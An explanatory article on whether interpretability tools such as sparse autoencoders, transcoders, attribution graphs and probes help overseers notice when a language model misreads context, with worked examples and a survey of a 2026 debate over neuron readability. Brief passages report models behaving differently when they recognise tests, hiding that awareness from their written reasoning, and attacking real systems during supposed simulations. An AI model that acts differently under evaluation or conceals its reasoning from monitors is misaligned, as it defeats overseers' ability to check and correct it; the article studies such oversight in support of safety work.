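# Do Sparse or Readable Model Internals Help People Notice When a Language Model Misreads Context?

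## What misreading context means, and what an overseer would need to notice it

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its context is everything it is given when it answers: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any attached documents, and the instructions that describe the job and the setting. A model misreads context when it acts on a wrong understanding of that material. Its answer can be fluent, polite and self-consistent and still miss what the person asked.

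That makes the error hard to catch from outside. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained networks, has tools that turn part of a model's internal state into something a person can read. The hope is that an overseer (the person responsible for noticing and correcting a model's errors) will see the misunderstanding there. For this to work, the relevant information has to be inside the model, the tool has to show it correctly, and a person who sees it has to catch more errors than a person who does not. Evidence for one of these conditions is often presented as if it established the others.

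### Four things a model can misread

In the simplest case, the model picks the wrong sense of a word. Suppose a British committee secretary asks a model to tell members that the chair wants to table the budget. In Britain that means putting it up for discussion, but in the United States it means postponing it. A model that takes the American sense will write a well-written email announcing a postponement. *PragReST* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers on a test of implied meaning, and one of its tags covers the related error of sticking to the literal wording when the context calls for another reading.

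A model can also misread the user. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of someone who rarely shows their work, says they are proud of this piece, and presents a birdhouse. They want appreciation, and the typical failure is to offer feedback. Mistakes about who the user is can do more damage. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed a chatbot's internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the estimate set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A model that wrongly took a user for poor could give the same false answer, with no hint of where it came from.

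Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and a later amendment and asks how much notice to give. The model might quote the lease and overlook the amendment, or give the period that is customary elsewhere. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text and images, distinguishes between failures where the model misses the evidence, attaches it to the wrong person or page, or lets its prior knowledge override it. A required document can also be missing. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes a test that removes one of the articles a task requires and checks whether the model points out the gap or carries on as if it had read the article.

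Finally, a model can misread its situation. An office assistant program told to clear out old customer records might mistake the live database for a practice copy, or a colleague's passing remark for permission. In 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation. How a model reads its situation can strongly affect its behaviour even when it reads it correctly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened its evaluation awareness, meaning its internal representation that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

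*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding purely by behaviour. Under this definition, a model understands a user's intent if it gives the same spread of answers to every wording of that intent and a different spread when the intent differs. The paper acknowledges that this may be too strict. The definition is also of little use to an overseer who has only one answer and cannot see how the model would have responded to other wordings.

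### What there is to read inside a model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 3,584 activations per token in each layer. That comes to about 100,000 activations for a single token and 30 million for a message of 300 tokens.

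Researchers look for patterns in the model's activations because no single number there stands for "this user is British". A feature is a pattern that tends to appear when a particular concept is present, and a label is the short description that a person or another model gives to it. The label is a guess from examples, and the same pattern may also appear for other reasons.

A readout is any report of what the activations contain, shown to a person or a program. It may be a list of labels from a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. It may be a percentage from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept. Or it may be a sentence from a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations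 of LLM Activations*.

Chain of thought is different from model internals, though people often mention them together. It is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and it may not include everything that shaped the answer. It is easy to read and sometimes makes a misreading obvious ("the user would like suggestions for improving the birdhouse"), but it can also leave the misreading out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was under evaluation but did not say so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without words, and gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

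### Wrong inside, or right inside and not acted on

Two quite different things can lie behind the same bad answer, and they ask different things of an overseer.

In one kind of misreading, the internal representation is wrong. The model that announced the postponement has activations that represent postponing, and a faithful readout would show that. The readout and the email agree, so nothing stands out. The overseer has to recognize from the secretary's nationality or the rest of the agenda that "the chair wants to delay the budget" is false. The tool makes the model's assumption explicit, which may well help, but does not mark it as an error.

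In the other case, the model represents the context correctly, but its words or actions don't follow that representation. Kwon built pairs of messages that end in identical words, so that only an earlier clause shows whether the sender wants praise or criticism. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a probe told the two apart perfectly, even for phrasings that were not in its training data, where a classifier based only on the words performed at chance. Yet the model's default reply respected the wish for recognition only 65% of the time. Adding a related direction to the activations raised this to 98%, which suggests that the model could act on the information, something a probe alone would not have shown. All six models in the main comparison represented the intent, but three of them showed this failure.

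Here the warning sign is a mismatch between the model's internals and its output, which a program could in principle flag without knowing the right answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports similar mismatches in five models, where a probe often finds the correct option when the model has picked another. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model judges that a task needs an external tool with whether it then calls one. In one version of Qwen3-235B, correct judgement without the matching action was about 43 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the version that reasons at length first, the difference was about 2 points. Sometimes the mismatch is already in the text, and an overseer can catch it just by reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that wrote down a correct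 interpretation of a question and then a database query that did not follow it.

Basu and colleagues report the most striking figures of this sort. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 (45%) of the 144 medically hazardous cases in a set of 400. A probe on its activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. But a physician had written 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell written cases from real ones would score about 83% on the same measure. The gap between what the model encodes and what it reports may therefore be real but smaller than it looks.

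Both patterns differ from ignorance. A model that has never learned what notice period the law requires can read the tenant's question correctly and still be unable to answer it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates models that lack the correct answer from models that have it and answer wrongly anyway. Both patterns also differ from bad reasoning on a correct reading, as when the model takes in both the lease and the amendment but miscounts the days. In both cases, a readout of how the model understood the question would correctly show no problem.

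In practice the categories overlap. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge tag failures in 8,282 written answers from small open models, with separate tags for "context misread", "knowledge gap" and "logical failure". The judge tagged 2,727 answers, about a third, as misreads. Of these, 10.4% were correct, against 87.2% of the rest. But the judge was given the correct answer, so it could easily have called an answer a misreading because it was wrong. The published counts and accuracies also imply that at least about 1,500 wrong answers carry both the misread and knowledge-gap tags. The one-third figure is therefore a rough indication of how often a judge tags misreading in hard test questions, and should not be taken as a rate for everyday use.

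### Four links between an activation and a caught error

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the text lacks the information, the text contains it but is hard to understand, or the text is clear and the monitor still judges wrongly. Readouts of activations can fail in much the same ways. A fourth consideration is whether the readouts were worth the effort.

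To notice a misreading from a model's activations, an overseer needs the relevant information to be present in them. There is some direct evidence that it is for supplied documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) finds that a linear boundary in the activations separates cases where a document conflicts with the model's own knowledge from cases where the two agree.

Fidelity means that the readout correctly reports the information in the activations. A feature labeled "legal deadlines" that also responds to train timetables will mislead anyone who trusts the label, no matter how much information the activations contain.

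Recognition means the person notices the readout and interprets it correctly. A correct label in a list of two hundred doesn't help if nobody notices it. If the model's representation of the context is wrong, the person also needs enough outside knowledge to recognize the error.

A readout adds value if the person does better with it than with the output and the chain of thought alone. This is the link that studies most easily skip. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, as half of them did. The model answered YES every time, while a probe of its internals ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. However, most of that information was also available in the scores a model gives every possible next word before it picks one. The gap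 between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. The scores were shifted towards YES, so moving one threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any look at the layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the output scores was under one percentage point. The task was formal logic, and most users see only words and no scores, so the result does not carry over directly to misread emails. It does show how much a comparison with a simpler method can change the estimate of what a probe adds. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with simpler methods, including reading the chain of thought, and adding complexity only once they have failed.

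Different kinds of evidence can test different links.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traced cases, in which researchers follow one misreading through a model | Presence; fidelity too, if they alter the internal state and the answer changes as the readout predicts | How often the method works, and whether anyone would have looked there unprompted |
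| Automatic benchmarks | Presence and fidelity; added value for a program, if a simpler method runs on the same items | Anything about people |
| Tests of labels | Fidelity | Whether an accurate label helps anyone |
| Experiments with people | Recognition; added value, if a comparison group sees only the output and chain of thought | Whether the result holds for other tasks and other overseers |
| Specialist audits | Recognition by experts; added value, if another team works without the tool | Whether a non-specialist could do the same |
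| Real incidents | Presence and fidelity under real conditions | Recognition beforehand, since investigators already know that something went wrong |

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose all the technical parts work reasonably well. A service handles 10,000 requests, and the model misreads 100 of them (1%). A readout flags 80% of the misread requests and 5% of the other 9,900. The overseer then receives 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 14% of the 575 flags are right.

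The overseer has to examine about seven flagged requests to find each real misreading. That is still far fewer than when checking at random, where finding 80 misreadings would mean reading some 8,000 requests. But six out of seven flags are false alarms, and a person who learns this may start to dismiss flags without checking them, including the true ones. The 20 misreadings that raised no flag also remain among the 9,425 unflagged requests, which now look safer than before.

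The false-alarm rate is the main reason so few of the readout's flags are correct. A readout that caught every misreading but kept the 5% false-alarm rate would be right in only 17% of its flags. One that still caught 80% of misreadings but wrongly flagged only 1% of correctly read requests would be right in 45%. The share of requests that are misread matters just as much. Of the real patient messages that Basu and colleagues collected, 12 of 200 (6%) were hazardous, and at that rate the original readout would be right about half the time. Test sets in which half the items are errors are common because they are convenient, but they make a readout look far more useful than it would be to someone monitoring ordinary traffic.

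The arithmetic also rests on the assumptions that the overseer recognises every true alarm on inspection and would have missed all 80 misreadings without the readout. If the overseer would already have caught 60 of them by reading the answers and the chain of thought, the readout adds 20 catches, along with 495 false alarms.

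## How sparse methods break a model's state into readable parts

Some false alarms come from the readout tool itself. If it divides the activations into the wrong parts, it can show a misunderstanding the model never had or give a real one a harmless label. Sparse methods are all meant to describe the model's state with few parts, but they choose those parts in different ways. Since October 2026, researchers have publicly debated whether the most popular way of choosing them was ever necessary.

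### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The neuron is the natural place to start reading a model's state. A language model's neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one per layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the activations that reach it, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that result, and adds the product to the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer.

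Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are the wrong unit for human understanding because many of them respond to unrelated things. An overseer therefore can't identify the concepts in a model's state just by looking up the active neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a later account of its work on Claude, Anthropic wrote that each concept is spread across many neurons, which each take part in many concepts.

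The leading explanation was superposition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines a network in superposition as one that represents features along directions that are not at right angles, each involving several neurons. This lets the network represent more features than it has neurons.

The Qwen model that missed medical hazards has 3,584 activations per token in each layer. A space with 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition uses these extra directions to fit more features into a layer than it has activations. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√3,584, or about 1.7%, so one active feature disturbs the reading of another by about 1.7% of its strength, which is harmless. With 100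 unrelated features active at equal strength, the disturbances partly cancel and typically total about 17%. With 3,584 active, the noise would be as large as a real signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. That is plausible for concepts, since a sentence about leases is rarely also about Hebrew grammar or birdhouses.

Researchers can use the same fact to try to undo the packing. They look for a large set of directions from which any single activation can be built using only a few. In an early demonstration on a small model, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. With this method, an overseer would read perhaps a few dozen active features for each token instead of thousands of numbers, and each feature would have one meaning.

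Sparse methods are meant to break a model's state into a few active parts that people can read. The training procedure rewards having few active parts, but it does not specify what those parts should mean.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations recorded from a language model, which itself stays unchanged. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give the usual form in three lines:

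z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and z is a much longer list of feature strengths. The first line, the encoder, subtracts a baseline, b_dec, from x and then measures how far the result points in the direction of each row of W_enc. The numbers in b_enc act as thresholds. In its simplest version, σ replaces every negative result with zero, so most entries in z are zero.

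The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and z_i measures how strongly feature i is active on that token. The rebuilt activation, x̂, is the baseline plus the sum of each direction multiplied by its strength.

Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss in the third line, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Trainers usually also hold every column of W_dec at a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long.

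The number of features in an SAE is also a choice. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for each layer they studied in Google's small Gemma 3 models. A larger set can capture finer concepts, but it needs more labels, so there are more chances for a label to be wrong.

### A sentence about a bank

Take the sentence "We changed some money at the bank on the first day of our holiday." To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the model has only two activations at the word "bank", and that they are (1.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the SAE has three feature directions, each of length 1, and no baseline:

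- "bank as lender": (1, 0)
- "bank as riverside": (0, 1)
- "holiday": (0.6, 0.8)

Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so this is superposition in miniature.

Lender at strength 1 plus holiday at strength 1 gives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), which is exactly the activation, and the strengths add up to 2. Lender at 1.6 plus riverside at 0.8 gives the same activation, but those strengths add up to 2.4. Both descriptions use two features, so counting features would not distinguish them. Choosing the smaller sum of strengths selects lender plus holiday, the description that fits the sentence.

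A cruder tool might skip the decomposition and measure how far the activation points in each direction separately, a calculation called projection.

| Method | Lender | Riverside | Holiday | What the strengths rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse decomposition | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8), total strength 2 |
| Lender and riverside only | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | (1.6, 0.8), total strength 2.4 |
| Projection onto each direction | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | (2.56, 2.08), which is wrong |

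Projection gives riverside a score of 0.8, half that of lender. The whole 0.8 comes from the holiday direction, which points partly the same way as the riverside direction. An overseer who saw the score would reasonably suspect that the model had partly represented the traveller as being on a river bank, even though it had interpreted the sentence correctly.

The penalty distorts the correct answer slightly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when lender and holiday each have a strength of about 0.97, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Newer designs, such as Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, improve the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A real encoder can also only approximate the best combination, because it makes one pass of multiplication and thresholding instead of searching.

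If the SAE were too small to learn "holiday", the only exact description would be lender 1.6 and riverside 0.8, the same false alarm that projection gave. The reconstruction error would be zero, so the usual measure of an SAE's quality would not reveal the problem. A higher penalty could remove riverside, but only at λ = 1.6 or more, and at λ = 1.6 the strength of lender falls to 0.8. The overseer cannot tell from this one sentence that a concept is missing. Other sentences would help, because "bank as riverside" would keep appearing in text about holidays with no river in it.

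Even with all three features available, the description with the lowest total activation can be false. Suppose a sentence is about a lender whose branch stands on a river bank, and the model represents both facts at full strength, as (1, 1). Lender at 1 plus riverside at 1 rebuilds this state with a total activation of 2. Holiday at 1.25 plus lender at 0.25 also rebuilds it, with a total of only 1.5. The sparse description therefore includes a holiday the sentence never mentions and leaves out the river. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because directions overlap far less in thousands of dimensions. But training selects features that keep total activation low on average for ordinary text, and many misreadings are unusual combinations of concepts, so an SAE may be least reliable on some of the inputs an overseer most wants to check.

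### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered but unlabeled directions, or features. To label one, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but when there are tens of thousands, another language model writes the labels.

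The method favours the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If those passages all concern holidays, the feature's label will be "holiday", even if it responds to other things at half that strength. A label also describes only what comes before the feature becomes active, not how the feature then affects the answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), has a good example of the second problem. A neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which someone would have consulted to learn what the neuron is for, does not mention John.

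Better procedures test a description before accepting it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on a neuron, write a description and submit it to several checks. In one check, a judge model that saw only the description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers then replaced the neuron's real activations with these guesses, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

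The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of these, because random text is an easy contrast. The description "money" would distinguish passages that activate a currency-exchange neuron from random ones very well, but it would still mislead someone who needed to tell exchanging money from borrowing it. A harder test would use passages that differ only in the point at issue. The replacement test comes closer to what matters, because a vague description would produce bad guesses.

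### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a model's state at one point. An overseer may also want to know how a wrong reading arose and whether it affected the answer, and researchers use transcoders for this. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the activations that go into an MLP block and predicts what the block will add to the residual stream. For a block with input x and output y, the transcoder computes features z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and predicts ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec. Its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the sparsity penalty. The original block mixes its inputs across thousands of neurons at once, while the transcoder does roughly the same work with a few active features, each with one input direction and one output direction. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, calls such features a "circuit" when they combine to form an algorithm.

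An attribution graph shows the circuit for one prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic describe the most widely used version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their transcoder features read at one layer and can write to all later ones, so the graph avoids long chains of features that only pass the same information along.

The researchers first run the unmodified model on the prompt and record its activations, then swap in the transcoders. Because the transcoders are imperfect, the researchers also give each block an error node, which adds the exact difference between the predicted and real outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns, which specify the earlier tokens each token draws information from.

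With the patterns frozen, one feature's influence on a later one is the first feature's strength times the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. Suppose a later feature, "exchanging currency", reads along (0.5, 0.5) and has a threshold of 0.2. In the bank sentence, lender contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and holiday contributes 1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.7. Together they give 1.2, and subtracting the threshold leaves the feature with strength 1.0. The graph shows an arrow of 0.5 from lender and one of 0.7 from holiday.

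The last arrows lead to the words the model might say next. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use a simple version of this calculation for multiple-choice questions, multiplying a feature's strength by how far its direction points towards the correct answer rather than the strongest wrong one. A feature can be more active whenever the model is wrong and still score near zero. Such a feature may help predict the error without directly pushing the model towards it.

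A full graph has too many arrows to read. The researchers delete the weakest arrows, group features with similar labels, and arrange what remains into a diagram that runs from the prompt's words to the answer. They use judgement in deciding what to delete and what to group.

Researchers then test the diagram by changing the model's activations. To set a feature of strength a to a new strength τ, they add (τ − a) times its direction. Removing holiday from the bank sentence turns (1.6, 0.8) into (1, 0), and "exchanging currency" should fall from 1.0 to 0.3. If the model behaves that way, the arrow from holiday has passed the test.

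This tests a feature's influence much better than it tests the feature's label, as the SAE without a holiday feature shows. Its graph would have an arrow of 0.8 from lender and one of 0.4 from riverside, again totaling 1.2. Someone could remove riverside, predict that "exchanging currency" will fall to 0.6, and find that it does. The prediction succeeds because that direction does influence the later feature. But the model never took the sentence to involve a river, so an overseer who treated the successful test as confirmation would become more certain that the model had misread the sentence when it had not.

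The error nodes give some protection because a large one marks a part of the computation that the labels don't cover, but they don't help in this example, where the error is zero. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what the model did with the information that reached a token, but not why it drew on one passage rather than another. That reason may be all the tenant needs to know about why the model quoted the lease and overlooked the amendment.

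A graph also describes the replacement model as much as the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest set of transcoders for a small 18-layer model without error nodes, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the replacement match the original exactly, but these corrections have no labels.

### Models trained with few connections

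All these methods approximate an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models to have simpler workings from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (the strengths of connections inside the network) in every part of the model and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

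SAEs and transcoders limit how many features are active at once, while a weight-sparse model limits how many of its parts are connected. Limiting connections is more directly useful for tracing a computation, because most of the possible paths do not exist.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. The circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar general performance.

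The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers could follow each connection and check what happened when they removed it, so they didn't have to guess what each part did from the passages that activated it most.

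Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models that people use for questions about leases and medical symptoms are thousands of times larger.

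They also tried using a sparse model to help read an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match an already trained ordinary model, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer, so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model would carry over to the ordinary one. Early results were encouraging for simple tasks. But an overseer relying on such a pair would need to know that the translation was accurate for the request at hand, and SAEs have the same fidelity problem.

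### The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are readable

If superposition is mostly a mistake, much of this machinery solves a problem that ordinary models do not have. Evidence for that view had been building. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. The team built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons, without training a dictionary.

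The argument reached a wider public in October with Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which revisits the cases that first persuaded the field. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find some of them. One was a circuit in InceptionV1, discovered by Cammarata and Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

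People could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed readable. Superposition predicts that a network with too little room will represent unrelated things in the same neuron. In Cammarata's networks, a smaller model instead had coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several.

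The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata looks at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so their figures are not directly comparable.

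Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs that develop from its original one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The combination looks arbitrary to someone who sees the neuron only at the end of training. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

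Critics replied within weeks, and *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three of the replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture significantly.

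Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they concern different things. A person can know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain why the model misread a particular email, because the misreading depends on how thousands of neurons combined. Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

These replies came before the technical paper, which Tigges and colleagues published on 10 November. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the active parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the others to zero, the model's average prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. For this one model, the results answer the charge that the idea was a hunch. But an average over ordinary text could still hide damage on rare or difficult passages, where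 misreadings are likely to occur.

In this model, 7.8% still means 320 neurons for every token in every layer, so a 300-token message has 96,000 strong activations in a single layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number kept per token rose about twentyfold, which leaves a reader with far more to read.

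Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, people may not need a dictionary to read neurons, but they still have to separate overlapping directions in the residual stream, where Nourbakhsh and colleagues used SAEs. The bank example still applies there.

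Anthropic published its own re-examination on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so its label need not change with depth. Facts were distributed across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and a person could have made sense of them.

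The words "at once" matter to anyone looking for misreadings. A neuron can pass this test and still leave the context ambiguous. The neuron that promotes "John" passes because it adds only the name, but an overseer who sees it active cannot tell whether the model is representing a password cracker or an evangelist. If the model might have confused the two, the overseer would have to look at the neuron's neighbours.

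By then the two best-known interpretability teams had moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that is useful for safety within 6 to 18 months. A few neurons that give reliable warnings would be useful for such work even if the rest of the network remained unexplained.

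In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most strongly and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar wording, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons therefore have an advantage when nobody has labeled examples of a misreading. An overseer who knows which misreading to look for and can collect examples of it will usually do better to train a classifier.

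## How probes and written descriptions report a model's state

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations for one token, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and w·a means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If w·a + b is 0, the probability is 50%; a total of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels on a set of examples.

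A probe's percentage is easy to read and to show to a chatbot user. But if half of the probe's training examples were misreadings, the probe will overstate the risk of misreading in ordinary use, where misreadings are much rarer.

### A direction made from two averages

The difference-in-means method does without most of the training. Take the secretary who writes that the chair wants to table the budget. Researchers could collect messages where the model's answers show that it took "table" to mean postpone, and others where it took the word to mean put up for discussion. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the model has two activations at that word, averaging (3, 1) in the postponement messages and (1, 2) in the discussion messages. The direction is the difference between the averages, v = (2, −1), and the score of any activation a is

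s = a·v / ‖v‖²

where ‖v‖² is the squared length of v, here 4 + 1 = 5. The postponement average scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1 and the discussion average (2 − 2)/5 = 0. Dividing by ‖v‖² always puts the two averages exactly one unit apart. A new message with activations (2.5, 1.5) scores 0.7, which is closer to postponement.

The discussion average is zero only because of the numbers in this example. If (1, 0) were added to every activation, every score would rise by 0.4 with no change in how the model reads the context. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the two averages.

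The direction also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups. Suppose the postponement messages all came from American offices and mentioned dollars, and a third activation tracks dollars. The averages might then be (3, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 0), which gives v = (2, −1, 3) and ‖v‖² = 14. With a cut-off at 0.5, this score goes wrong in both directions:

| The model's reading | Dollars mentioned | Activations | Score |
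| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postpone | Yes | (3, 1, 3) | 1.00 |
| Discuss | No | (1, 2, 0) | 0.00 |
| Discuss | Yes | (1, 2, 3) | 0.64, a false alarm |
| Postpone | No | (3, 1, 0) | 0.36, a miss |

A trained probe can avoid this if the examples include some British messages about dollars, because training then penalises any weight on currency. If each meaning always appears with the same currency, either method may learn to detect currency instead of meaning.

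Real models have far more activations, which makes trained probes easy to overfit. With 3,584 activations per token, some linear boundary will almost always split up to 3,585 examples into any two groups, even groups drawn at random. So a perfect result on the training examples is no evidence that the model represents the concept. The probe has to work on new examples, preferably ones that other people wrote in other settings.

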